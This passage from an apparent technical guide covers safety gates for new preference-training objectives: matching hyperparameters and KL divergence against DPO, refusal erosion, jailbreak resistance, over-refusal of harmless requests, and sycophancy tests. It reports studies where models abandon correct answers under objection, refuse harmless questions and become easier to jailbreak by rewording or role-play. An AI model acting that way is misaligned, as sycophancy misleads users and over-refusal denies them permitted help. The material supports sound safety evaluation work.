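| 0.050 | −0.44 | +0.40 | 6.9 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | −0.09 | 8.3 |

Logic scores were highest at middle values of β and lower at both ends of the range. In LLaMA-2-7B, the preference margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 values of β, so choosing β by the margin would have favoured the models that were worst at logic. Mistral-7B did not show this pattern (its correlation was +0.27).

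The shape of the Mistral curve is less certain. There were only three logic probes, and the positive scores are small compared with the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of about 0.13 at β = 0.006. The sycophancy scores were even noisier. At β = 0.01, the main sweep's single run scored +1.25 on the two probes for resisting false claims, but five seeds in a later experiment with the same settings averaged −0.75. A gate that relied on one run could therefore have passed or failed the same objective by chance.

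That later experiment tested whether damage from a high β can be undone. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 averaged +0.29 on logic, while those trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged −0.12. Pollanen concludes that the loss persisted after β came down. But the second group trained for twice as long, which could also explain the difference, and no group trained for 400 steps at 0.01.

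Larger studies confirm that settings matter. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, varied β and the learning rate together. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst DPO settings differed by 295 points on an Elo scale of chat quality, while DPO's whole gain over the starting model was 176, and the worst settings left the model below its starting point. New losses can be even more sensitive. DiscoPOP, for example, got stuck at one extreme of β and collapsed at the other. If settings can change a model this much under a single loss, comparing two losses at one β each gives little evidence about the losses themselves.

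### Three ways to match the arms

Giving every arm the same β, learning rate and number of steps is the simplest approach, but it doesn't isolate the objective because the same settings have different effects in different losses. At ρ = 0, where training starts, the slope is β/2 for DPO, β for the hinge loss and 2β for IPO's squared loss, (βρ − 1)². With plain gradient descent, IPO's first step is therefore four times as large as DPO's. Using DPO's β for SimPO makes no sense. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a search from 0.005 to 1 for DPO but only 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. Equal settings can make a candidate look safe because it has barely trained, or dangerous because it has trained much harder than the comparator.

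A mismatched learning rate can make even DPO look like a new objective. Kruzhilov divides the DPO loss by β and subtracts a constant, which leaves its minimum where it was. At β = 0.1 the new loss has gradients ten times as large, so with plain gradient descent and an unchanged learning rate it would look like a more aggressive objective. After Kruzhilov rescaled the learning rate, eight pairs of runs showed no significant difference in chat quality or instruction following. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) offers a way to catch some such cases before training, by rewriting objectives in a standard form in which equivalent ones match. The check takes little compute, and AI systems that propose hundreds of losses are likely to produce some duplicates.

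Tuning each objective separately is fairer. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight objectives with the same search, over at least six values of β and four learning rates, and many of the advantages that earlier papers had claimed over DPO disappeared. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Arena-Hard scores of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO ranged from 19.0 to 21.5, with margins of error of about two points. Four objectives that score each answer separately did worse, at 13.5 to 17.3. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test safety, so objectives with similar helpfulness scores could still differ on refusals. Feuer and colleagues' results suggest that they may, since ORPO lowered the starting model's safety score, while IPO raised it slightly from the same starting point.

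Tuning can distort a safety comparison in two ways. First, one objective may be tuned more thoroughly than the other. The *Pre-DPO* search began with seven settings for DPO and twelve for SimPO, which gave SimPO more chances of a lucky score. Second, the tuned settings depend on what the developers tune for. In Mahadik and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for chat was a fifth of the best rate for a group of fixed-answer tests, including one of truthfulness. If tuning for helpfulness moves the candidate's model further from its starting point than DPO's, a drop in refusals may come mostly from that extra distance rather than from the shape of the loss.

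Comparing models at equal KL divergence from the starting model removes this difference. The need for it is clearest in work on over-optimization, in which a model keeps improving on its training objective while its answers get worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β. As KL rose, GPT-4's preference for the summaries first rose and then fell. Runs with loose constraints did best after only a quarter of the data and got worse from there. The results fitted a curve that earlier researchers had found for RLHF:

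$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Here *R* is quality and *a* and *b* are fitted constants. Quality peaks where the slope is zero, at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). IPO generally ended with a lower KL than DPO at the same β and was less prone to over-optimization. A comparison at equal β would therefore make IPO look less damaging than DPO partly because IPO had stayed closer to the reference model.

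Recent comparisons often plot quality against KL over a range of settings. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) did so for DPO and three variants, with four values of β each, and one variant, ε-DPO, reached a higher peak quality than DPO. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that the best KL distance must depend on the number of preference pairs in the data. A distance that is safe with 60,000 pairs may be too large with 6,000.

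KL has to be measured directly because it can't be inferred from the training loss. Kruzhilov trained two DPO models, one with twice the β and half the learning rate of the other. Their validation losses were almost identical, but their KL differed by a factor of about three and their AlpacaEval win rates by about 14 percentage points. The loss depends only on the product of β and the gap ρ, so a larger β can offset a smaller gap.

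An equal-KL comparison can hide a large change in refusals because KL is averaged over prompts. Evaluators should match the arms on ordinary prompts and report KL on harmful requests separately, because matching on harmful requests would remove part of the effect they want to measure. Equal KL can also hide the risk of an objective that tends to move the model too far. If a candidate is safe at DPO's KL but its best settings produce twice that KL, users will get the model with twice the KL. Evaluators therefore need the tuned comparison to judge the model that developers would release, and the equal-KL comparison to find out why it differs from DPO.

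### A worked design

A comparison using two preference datasets, two starting checkpoints from different model families, three values of β and three seeds needs 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 runs per objective, or 72 for DPO and the candidate. Supervised training has no β, so it needs 12 runs, for a total of 84. At four GPU-hours per run, as in the DiscoPOP recipe, this takes 336 GPU-hours. Each further candidate adds 36 runs, since the DPO and supervised runs can be reused.

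The comparison starts with short pilot runs to choose a learning rate for each objective on each combination of dataset and checkpoint. Mahadik and colleagues found that scores after about 30% of training predicted the final ranking of settings fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.63 to 0.90. Four learning rates on four combinations make 16 pilot runs per objective, which use about as much compute as five full runs. The evidence for stopping early comes from chat and fixed-answer tests, so safety tests should be run only on models from the full runs.

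In the main runs, β takes the value that looked best in earlier work and one value well to each side. Evaluators save checkpoints at each quarter of training, measure KL and run the safety tests on all of them, then read off the difference between candidate and DPO at the same KL, seed by seed. (How many test prompts each run needs is a matter for setting the thresholds.) The pattern across the arms points to the likely source of a fall in refusals:

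| Where refusals fall | Likely source |
| --- | --- |
| In all trained arms | The better answers, or further training of any kind |
| In DPO and the candidate, but not the supervised arm | The contrast between better and worse answers |
| In the candidate only, and not at equal KL | Stronger training |
| In the candidate only, at equal KL, in every combination | The objective |
| In the candidate only, at equal KL, in some combinations | The objective together with that dataset or checkpoint |

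When compute is short, the number of β values should be reduced first. Testing all three on one combination of dataset and checkpoint, and only the middle value on the others, halves the total to 18 runs per objective. Dropping the second checkpoint brings it to 12, and then also dropping the second dataset brings it to 9. The checkpoint should go before the dataset because the OLMo-3-7B results show how much the data alone can change a safety measurement. Each cut narrows the conditions for which the result holds.

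Cutting seeds or dropping the DPO comparator is worse, because then nobody can tell a real difference from noise or from the ordinary effects of preference training. Moving to a much smaller model is also a poor way to save compute, because the results may not carry over to larger models. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings for a 1.7-billion-parameter model were the worst of the nine they compared on the 4-billion-parameter one.

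## Testing refusals and resistance to jailbreaks

A refusal test gives a model harmful requests and counts how many it declines. The refusal rate *R_b* on a benchmark *b* is the number of refusals divided by the number of prompts. In this notation, the refusal erosion caused by preference training is

$$E_b = R_b(\text{before}) - R_b(\text{after})$$

The candidate and the DPO comparator start from the same checkpoint, so the candidate's additional loss in refusal rate, relative to DPO, is DPO's final refusal rate minus the candidate's.

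### How much refusal DPO removes

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured refusal erosion in small models. They made six copies of an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text (harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them). All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing, and the same DPO training on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with three seeds.

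Before DPO, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2%. They also scored within about a point of each other on instruction following and general ability. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points for the web-text model, to about 57%, and by 24.0 points for the safety-text model, to about 64%.

| Harmful requests from | Erosion, web text (points) | Erosion, safety text (points) |
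| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (harmful prompts only) | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Mean | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The two means differed by 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 across seeds, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the gap. The order of the training text also mattered. Two further copies each trained on both the safety text and filtered web text. The one that saw the safety text last lost about 21 points, while the one that saw it first lost about 36.

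Reinforcement learning also eroded refusals. When Lu, Tang and Cavallaro used it to teach the two models to find greatest common divisors, the web-text model lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety-text model lost 6.1. Neither DPO nor this training rewarded compliance with harmful requests, so the models lost refusals as a side effect of learning something else.

With preference pairs from Chatbot Arena instead of UltraFeedback, DPO removed only 9.1 and 6.8 points. The smaller drop can't be attributed to the data source alone, because the Chatbot Arena run also used fewer pairs (about 20,000 against 60,000) and fewer training steps (160 against 469). A lower learning rate also reduced the drop.

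These are tiny models from an early stage of pretraining, and the losses may be smaller in larger models. When Lu, Tang and Cavallaro repeated the experiment from a checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens, the advantage of the safety text shrank to about half a point. The web-text model still refused 99.7% of AdvBench requests after DPO.

These results show that a gate using a single checkpoint could pass or fail the same objective depending on the checkpoint. If the developers had decided to tolerate a loss of up to 28 points, DPO would have passed on the safety-text model and failed on the web-text model, although no test before DPO could distinguish the two. Measuring the candidate against DPO from the same checkpoint removes most of this problem, but the candidate's erosion beyond DPO's might also vary between checkpoints. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro did not test this because they compared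 starting points, not preference objectives. A candidate might match DPO on a checkpoint whose refusals are robust and do much worse than DPO on one whose refusals erode easily.

The 4-trillion-token result also shows how a screening test can pass every objective. If the models refuse 99.7% of requests after any training, the test can't distinguish a good objective from a moderately bad one. The comparison should include at least one checkpoint on which DPO is known to lower the refusal rate.

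### Likelihood displacement

A model can lose refusals through likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the better answer falls during training. In 2024, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In many of their training pairs, both answers were refusals, with one marked as better. The model represents two refusals similarly, so lowering the probability of the worse one also lowers that of the better one, and the lost probability can shift to compliant answers. In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

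Later work suggests that the damage depends on how the two answers in each pair differ. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained Gemma-2-9B with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with the safe answer preferred. Training made the safe answers much less probable, as in the 2024 work, but the share of harmful HarmBench requests that got an unsafe answer fell from 42.0% to 6.7%. However, the model also refused 11.1% of harmless requests, up from 2.0%, and a judge's rating of its ordinary answers fell from 4.37 to 3.58 out of 5.

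In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 21 preference datasets by pairing the answers of larger and smaller Qwen models. Only two of the datasets made an 8-billion-parameter model worse on general benchmarks, and in both cases the probabilities of the better and worse answers both fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that training made good behaviour less likely because both answers were much better than the model's own.

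Comparing log-probabilities can also miss differences in refusal. In the OLMo experiment, the average change in log-probability on held-out UltraFeedback answers was nearly the same in the two models (0.106 for web text and 0.099 for safety text), but their refusal losses differed by 8 points.

### Safety that survives, and where it doesn't

Helpfulness training does not always undo safety training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, and a judge scored each task from 0 to 3 for safety. Plaut defined persistence as

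$$\frac{S(\text{safety, then helpfulness}) - S(\text{helpfulness only})}{S(\text{safety only}) - S(\text{helpfulness only})}$$

where *S* is the average safety score. A value of 1 means that the helpfulness stage did no harm, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than if it had never had the safety stage. The result was 0.84.

This is good evidence that preference training need not erase safety, but most of the tasks were not about refusing. In one, a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete some files, and the safe response is to find out which files matter. Plaut also did the safety training immediately before the helpfulness training and used the safety-trained model as the reference model for the second stage. Plaut calls the study a new axis of analysis rather than a contradiction of the findings on chat models.

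Geng and colleagues' safety results are more relevant to chat models. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, and trained it with DPO on different datasets. In the table, "Qwen 3B over 1.5B" means that the larger model's answer always counted as better. Each score is an average over three benchmarks, and a higher score means a safer model.

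| Preference data | Refusing plain harmful requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Tülu 3 dataset | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 |

Refusals of plain requests barely changed, while resistance to jailbreaks fell by between 1 and 15 points. A gate that tested only plain requests would have passed all four models.

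Geng and colleagues suggest that the worst result arose because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so training a model to prefer Qwen 3B's answers made it easier to jailbreak too. This can't fully explain the losses, because Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B and its dataset still lowered the score by 8 points. Geng and colleagues also suspect the prompts, which all the datasets shared. Another possibility is that a jailbreak could still trigger harmful behaviour learned in pretraining. Earlier work described in the DPO survey by Liu, Fang and colleagues found that DPO teaches a model to bypass such behaviour but doesn't remove it.

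### What the benchmarks measure

A gate needs plain harmful requests, disguised ones, and harmless requests that look harmful. The usual benchmarks are these:

| Benchmark | Prompts | What a good model does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 520 plainly harmful instructions | Refuses |
| SORRY-Bench | About 9,200 potentially unsafe instructions, in more than 40 categories | Refuses |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, with or without automated attacks | Gives no harmful answer |
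| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests, meant for testing jailbreaks | Gives no useful harmful answer |
| XSTest | 250 harmless look-alikes and 200 harmful contrasts | Answers the harmless ones, refuses the harmful ones |
| OR-Bench | About 80,000 harmless look-alikes, with a hard subset of about 1,300, and a separate toxic set | Answers the look-alikes, refuses the toxic ones |

Results for harmful requests are given either as a refusal rate or as an attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that get an unsafe answer. The two don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can reply to a dangerous question with something vague and harmless, which is neither a refusal nor an unsafe answer.

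Studies sometimes use jailbreak benchmarks to test plain refusal. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used StrongREJECT's requests with no attack applied, and Geng and colleagues counted HarmBench among their tests of plain refusal. A "HarmBench score" may therefore not measure resistance to jailbreaks. Evaluators should record which attacks they applied, and test the candidate and the comparator with the same attacks and the same number of attempts. A model that resists one kind of attack can still fail against another. Some attacks wrap the request in a role-play, some add machine-generated text to it, and some use a second model to reword it repeatedly.

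Test prompts can also leak into training data. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro found that 196 of their 1,000 BeaverTails prompts overlapped with the sources of their safety text, 185 of them word for word. They removed the overlapping prompts before calculating the results above. The same check is worth running on any preference dataset that contains safety examples.

### Keyword matching and classifiers

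The simplest way to count refusals is to look for stock phrases. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro counted an answer as a refusal if any of ten phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", appeared in its first 300 characters. This method takes almost no computation and always labels a given answer the same way. To check it, they scored a new set of answers both by keyword and with WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals by their meaning. The two methods gave the same label to 97 to 99% of answers.

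That is high enough to measure large differences but not small ones. On the harmful XSTest prompts, the safety-text model's advantage in erosion was 13.2 points by keyword matching and 12.2 by WildGuard. On AdvBench it was 3.1 and 1.4, so more than half of this smaller advantage depended on the counting method.

The methods disagree when a model apologises and then complies, which keyword matching counts as a refusal, or when it declines in unusual words, which keyword matching misses. This matters for new objectives because preference training changes style. A model trained to say "That would hurt people, so let's look at something else" could appear to have lost its refusals, while one trained to begin every risky answer with an apology could appear to refuse more often. The agreement figure comes from closely related models trained with DPO, so evaluators have to check the detector again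 on each new kind of model.

A classifier is better for the final decision, with keyword matching as a quick check during training. But counting refusals does not measure harm. When Lu, Tang and Cavallaro used WildGuard to judge whether the answers were harmful, they found at most a weak difference between the two models, despite the gap in refusals. To address this, StrongREJECT's own grader gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer on how specific and convincing it is, so a vague or useless answer scores low even if the model didn't refuse.

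Harm classifiers can disagree badly. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored the same models with two of them, MD-Judge and Nemotron Safety Guard. The figures are attack success rates on HarmBench for Llama-3-8B.

| Model | MD-Judge | Nemotron Safety Guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any fine-tuning | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 93.5% | 81.5% |
| After DPO | 41.0% | 28.5% |

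MD-Judge rated the DPO model far safer than the original, while Nemotron Safety Guard rated it slightly less safe. The classifiers disagreed most on the model with no fine-tuning. It had not yet learned to answer as an assistant, so its output may have been rambling text that fitted neither label well. They agreed much more on the fine-tuned models, and both rated DPO safer than supervised fine-tuning. If two classifiers disagree about whether a change made a model more or less safe, someone needs to read the answers before deciding whether the model passes the gate.

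### Objectives with safety built in

Some preference objectives try to prevent these losses in the loss function itself. SafeDPO needs a label on every answer saying whether it is safe. If the better answer is unsafe and the worse one safe, it swaps them, and if both are unsafe, it drops the pair. In the form that Cherednichenko and Klypa give, the loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\rho - \Delta\,(h_l - h_w)\right)$$

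where *h* is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and Δ is a positive constant. When a safe answer beats an unsafe one, ρ has to be larger by Δ/β to bring the loss as low as DPO's. *BSO* (2026) points out that Δ is a heuristic addition and does not follow from the underlying problem of maximising helpfulness subject to a limit on harm.

Suan needs no safety labels in its loss. Its main term resembles DPO's but uses raw log-probabilities and loses force sooner on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A second term penalises any movement of either answer away from the reference model:

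$$\beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log\cosh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(y)\right)$$

This term distinguishes cases that have the same DPO loss. If the better answer's log-ratio falls by 5 and the worse one's falls by 15, ρ is 10 and the sum is 8.6. If the better answer's log-ratio rises by 5 and the worse one's falls by 5, ρ is still 10 but the sum is only 3.6. The penalty therefore directly discourages likelihood displacement.

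B-DPO, from Zhao and colleagues, multiplies the two log-ratios in ρ by separate weights. It gives less weight to whichever answer the model already associates more strongly with the prompt, to encourage the model to learn the difference between the answers rather than memorise one of them. CompassDPO is more a defence against bad labels than a safety term. After the first 30% of training, it softens the loss on a few pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label, in case the labels are wrong, and limits the influence of the pairs with the highest losses.

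Objectives designed for safety need to pass the same tests as any other candidate, because they are especially likely to do well on harmful requests by refusing too much.

### Reading refusals and over-refusals together

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared four objectives on eight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They gave each model supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, then preference training on safety pairs. The table shows scores averaged across the eight models.

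| Training | Attack success, HarmBench | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Answer quality, AlpacaEval (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

DPO had the lowest attack success, but it also made the models refuse almost a third of OR-Bench's harmless requests. For example, Mistral-12B refused to explain how to make a harmless virtual virus for teaching after training with DPO or SafeDPO, but answered after training with Suan.

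The quality column matters because a model that writes nonsense rarely writes anything dangerous, so a broken model can have a very low attack success rate. Gemma-2-9B trained with SafeDPO had a rate of 1.4% on AdvBench, but its answer quality had fallen from 4.37 to 2.13 and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 64% to 33%. Cherednichenko and Klypa treat safety scores from badly degraded models as irrelevant, and a gate should exclude them too.

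Suan's results look like the best compromise, but the comparison favours it. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan partly on XSTest and another safety benchmark, both of which they also used to report results, while they ran the other objectives with default settings. They also did not match the models for KL divergence from the reference model, so IPO's weak effect on harmful requests and its low over-refusal could both come from its tendency to stay closer to that model.

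The CompassDPO results show the same trade-off among objectives that all look very safe. After training on safety pairs, Llama-3.2-3B's attack success rate, averaged across four benchmarks and both classifiers, was 8.6% with DPO, 1.2% with Dr.DPO (another variant designed to withstand bad labels) and 1.0% with CompassDPO. All the preference-trained models often refused OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, and CompassDPO refused more than DPO but less than Dr.DPO. So part of CompassDPO's lead over DPO may come from greater general caution, but its narrow lead over Dr.DPO does not. Liu, Yang and colleagues call over-refusal an open limitation. When they discarded the highest-loss pairs instead of limiting their influence, attack success fell slightly further, but over-refusal rose and general ability dropped.

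Even the protection in the OLMo experiment looks less impressive when over-refusals are considered. As measured by WildGuard, DPO reduced refusals of OR-Bench's toxic prompts by 9.8 points less in the safety-text model than in the web-text model. The difference was larger on the hard harmless prompts, at 12.8 points. The safety text preserved a general tendency to refuse, with no sign that it helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

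A gate should not add the rates for harmful and harmless requests into one score. If a candidate refused 10 percentage points more of both, its gain on harmful requests would cancel its loss on harmless ones, and the total would not change. With a separate threshold for each rate, the candidate would fail for over-refusal. Separate rates also help to explain a failure. If refusals of both kinds of request fall, the model has probably become more compliant in general. If only refusals of harmful requests fall, it has become worse at telling the two kinds apart.

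### What an average can hide

Averages over different attacks can conceal a serious weakness. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with several objectives on the same safety data and reported the share of harmful requests that got a safe answer:

| Training | StrongREJECT requests, no attack | XSTest harmful prompts | Attack that adds text | Attack that rewords the request | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
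| None (starting model) | 47.1% | 75.0% | 77.0% | 32.0% | 57.8% |
| DPO | 70.3% | 79.0% | 65.3% | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| SimPO | 61.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 12.0% | 55.5% |
| SafeDPO | 72.2% | 81.5% | 46.7% | 78.0% | 69.6% |
| B-DPO | 73.5% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% | 79.5% |

SafeDPO raised the mean by almost 12 points but lowered resistance to one kind of attack by 30. SimPO made the model safer on StrongREJECT's plain requests but much easier to jailbreak by rewording them. The data were the same throughout, so these differences come from the objectives or from how strongly each one trained the model at the shared learning rate.

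Zhao and colleagues ran the table's rewording attack on only 50 requests, so B-DPO's lead over SafeDPO on that attack is a single request. They didn't test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the results don't show how much of B-DPO's advantage is over-refusal. SafeDPO's weakness also depended on the model. In Vicuna-7B, SafeDPO slightly improved resistance to the attack that adds text.

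Categories of harm raise the same problem. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024) defines an overall safety score as an average over six categories, one of them suicide and self-harm, with each category weighted by its number of prompts:

$$S = \frac{\sum_c |P_c|\, S_c}{\sum_c |P_c|}$$

Here *S_c* is the score in category *c* and |*P_c*| is the number of prompts in it. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, 50 of them about self-harm, and a candidate's refusal rate on those 50 falls from 90% to 50%. The overall score drops by only 2 points, and a gain of slightly over 2 points in the other categories would hide the loss. Weighting six categories equally would make the drop 6.7 points, which is easier to see but still easy to offset.

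Evaluators should therefore report each category and each kind of attack separately, and a severe loss in any one of them should be enough for the gate to block the candidate. Small losses are hard to detect in categories with few prompts. With 50 prompts and a refusal rate of 90%, the standard error is about 4 points, so the test would catch a drop to 50% but could easily miss a drop to 85%. Evaluators can add prompts to the categories where a small loss would matter most, or set wider margins for the rest.

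## Testing sycophancy

Testing whether a model abandons correct answers requires two user messages, a factual question and then an objection to the model's answer, whereas a refusal test requires only one. Blank and colleagues ran such a two-message test on models trained on the same preference data with seven different objectives, so their results are directly relevant to judging a new objective.

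They started with the 14,042 questions in MMLU and kept 1,000 of the 1,032 that all 49 of their models answered correctly. If each model had its own set of questions, a model that knew only the easy answers might look harder to sway. Using the same questions for every model avoids this, but the set leans towards easy questions.

After each correct answer, the user objects in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook shows the answer is wrong. No objection includes evidence or suggests another answer. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of readable second answers that are wrong, averaged over the 11 objections.

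### Seven objectives, one dataset

All the models in the table started from the same supervised fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B checkpoint. APO, from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, has two versions. APO-Zero raises the better answer's probability and lowers the worse one's, while APO-Down lowers both.

| Further training | Sycophantic agreement rate | Unreadable second answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.5% | 1.8% |
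| Supervised, on the better answers | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6.1% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 10.7% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 13.9% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7.4% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 48.9% |

No other preference objective did better than DPO, so the problem isn't specific to DPO's logistic loss. Supervised training raised the rate less than half as much.

The order of the seven is less certain. Blank and colleagues used each objective's recommended settings and did not match how far each one moved the model. ORPO's learning rate was eight times DPO's. The ranking is also uncertain because the rate leaves out unreadable answers. If all of IPO's unreadable answers had been correct, its rate would have been about 31%, no worse than DPO's. A gate should therefore limit unreadable answers too.

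### The models that wrote the answers

Nothing in the preference data looks sycophantic. Only 4% of the pairs come from conversations with more than one turn, and Blank and colleagues found just 11 pairs, out of about 260,000, in which a user corrects a fact. In those 11, both the preferred and the rejected answers accept the correction.

The cause seems to be the models that wrote the answers. For almost half the pairs, the OLMo developers took the better answer from Qwen3-32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. On the two-turn test, Qwen3-32B dropped 13.6% of its correct answers, while Qwen3-0.6B dropped only 0.6%. The OLMo model apparently picked up Qwen3-32B's tendency to give way by training on these pairs, even though no single answer shows it.

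DPO's implicit reward, β times an answer's log-ratio, suggests a way to predict the effect. If one model *C* writes every better answer and another model *R* every worse one, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of how much likelier *C* is than *R* to write a given answer. Blank and colleagues approximate this with the two models' sycophantic agreement rates:

$$\ln\left(\frac{s_C}{s_R}\right)$$

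Across 15 more DPO models trained on answers from different pairs of writers, this number explained 76% of the variation in sycophancy (R² = 0.76).

The predictor has exceptions. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), so training a model to prefer Qwen3-14B's answers should have lowered the trained model's sycophancy rate, but it rose to 24.5%. Among the Qwen writers, training a model to prefer the larger writer's answers always increased sycophancy, so the writer's size or the quality of its answers may also matter. With OLMo-2 writers, where the larger model is less sycophantic, the results matched the prediction.

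Reversing the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answer always counted as better, cut the rate to 0.6%, but it is not a remedy because it made the model much worse at answering the questions. Its accuracy on all of MMLU was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% under the original labels, partly because a fifth of its replies named no option within the length limit.

Removing suspicious examples didn't help either. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by how closely each one matched the change DPO made to the model's internal activations. In earlier work on a different fault, dropping 30,000 examples this way had reduced the behaviour by 63%. Here, dropping 60,000 barely changed the rate of sycophancy. The rate grew with the number of pairs, regardless of which pairs were used. Training on 10,000 random pairs from the Qwen data raised it to 14.3%, and training on 75,000 raised it to 31.1%, about the same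 as the full dataset.

Using answers from a more varied pool of models did help. In another large part of the OLMo data, the answers come from 23 models and GPT-4.1 chooses between them. Training on that part alone raised the rate to only 21.1%. In Tülu 3, whose preference data also come from a mixed pool, DPO lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in the Tülu data with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%.

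### How wording and length change the score

Small changes to the test can hide even a large rise in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a particular wrong option. The starting model gave way to these 97.5% of the time and the DPO model 96.7%, so a test with only these objections would have made DPO look harmless.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a similar effect when they audited SycEval, a benchmark whose objections escalate from a bare complaint to a fabricated citation. Models adopted the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often when the objection named it. Moving the formatting instruction from the objection to the original question raised the rate of giving way by 19.0 points in one small model and lowered it by 7.8 in another, on the same questions. Evaluators therefore need to test every model with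 the same set of several phrasings, since a new objective could change how a model reacts to any one of them.

Evaluators also need several replies to each question. If they record only the most likely reply, as Blank and colleagues did, a model that gives way on 20% of attempts can appear never to do so. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies per question.

Blank and colleagues also limited the second answer to 10 tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning. In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones when it had at most 96 tokens to respond to an objection. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, so the shorter limit had mostly hidden its ability to correct itself. A gate should allow full replies, at least on a sample large enough to check whether the short test ranks the models in the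 same order.

### Why DPO is not a sufficient baseline

Suppose a screening test compares new objectives only with DPO and allows the rate at which models abandon correct answers to rise by 3 percentage points. KTO would pass, with a rate of 33.6% against DPO's 31.6%, even though the KTO model abandons correct answers more than two and a half times as often as the model did before preference training.

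Developers therefore need to compare each candidate with the starting model as well as with DPO. If DPO is also much worse than the starting model, they probably need to change the data rather than the objective.

The starting model may already be sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In all nine, the model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. They conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

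On SycEval, they found that DPO raised OLMo 3's rate from 60.5% to 63.8%, a much smaller rise than Blank and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that OLMo 3, with or without DPO, nearly always gives way to SycEval's stronger objections, which name a wrong answer. The two studies agree about Tülu 3, whose SycEval rate fell from 50.9% to 45.1%. When the starting rate is this high, a candidate can match both baselines and still give way about half the time, so developers may also want to set an absolute limit on the rate.

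### When preference training amplifies agreement

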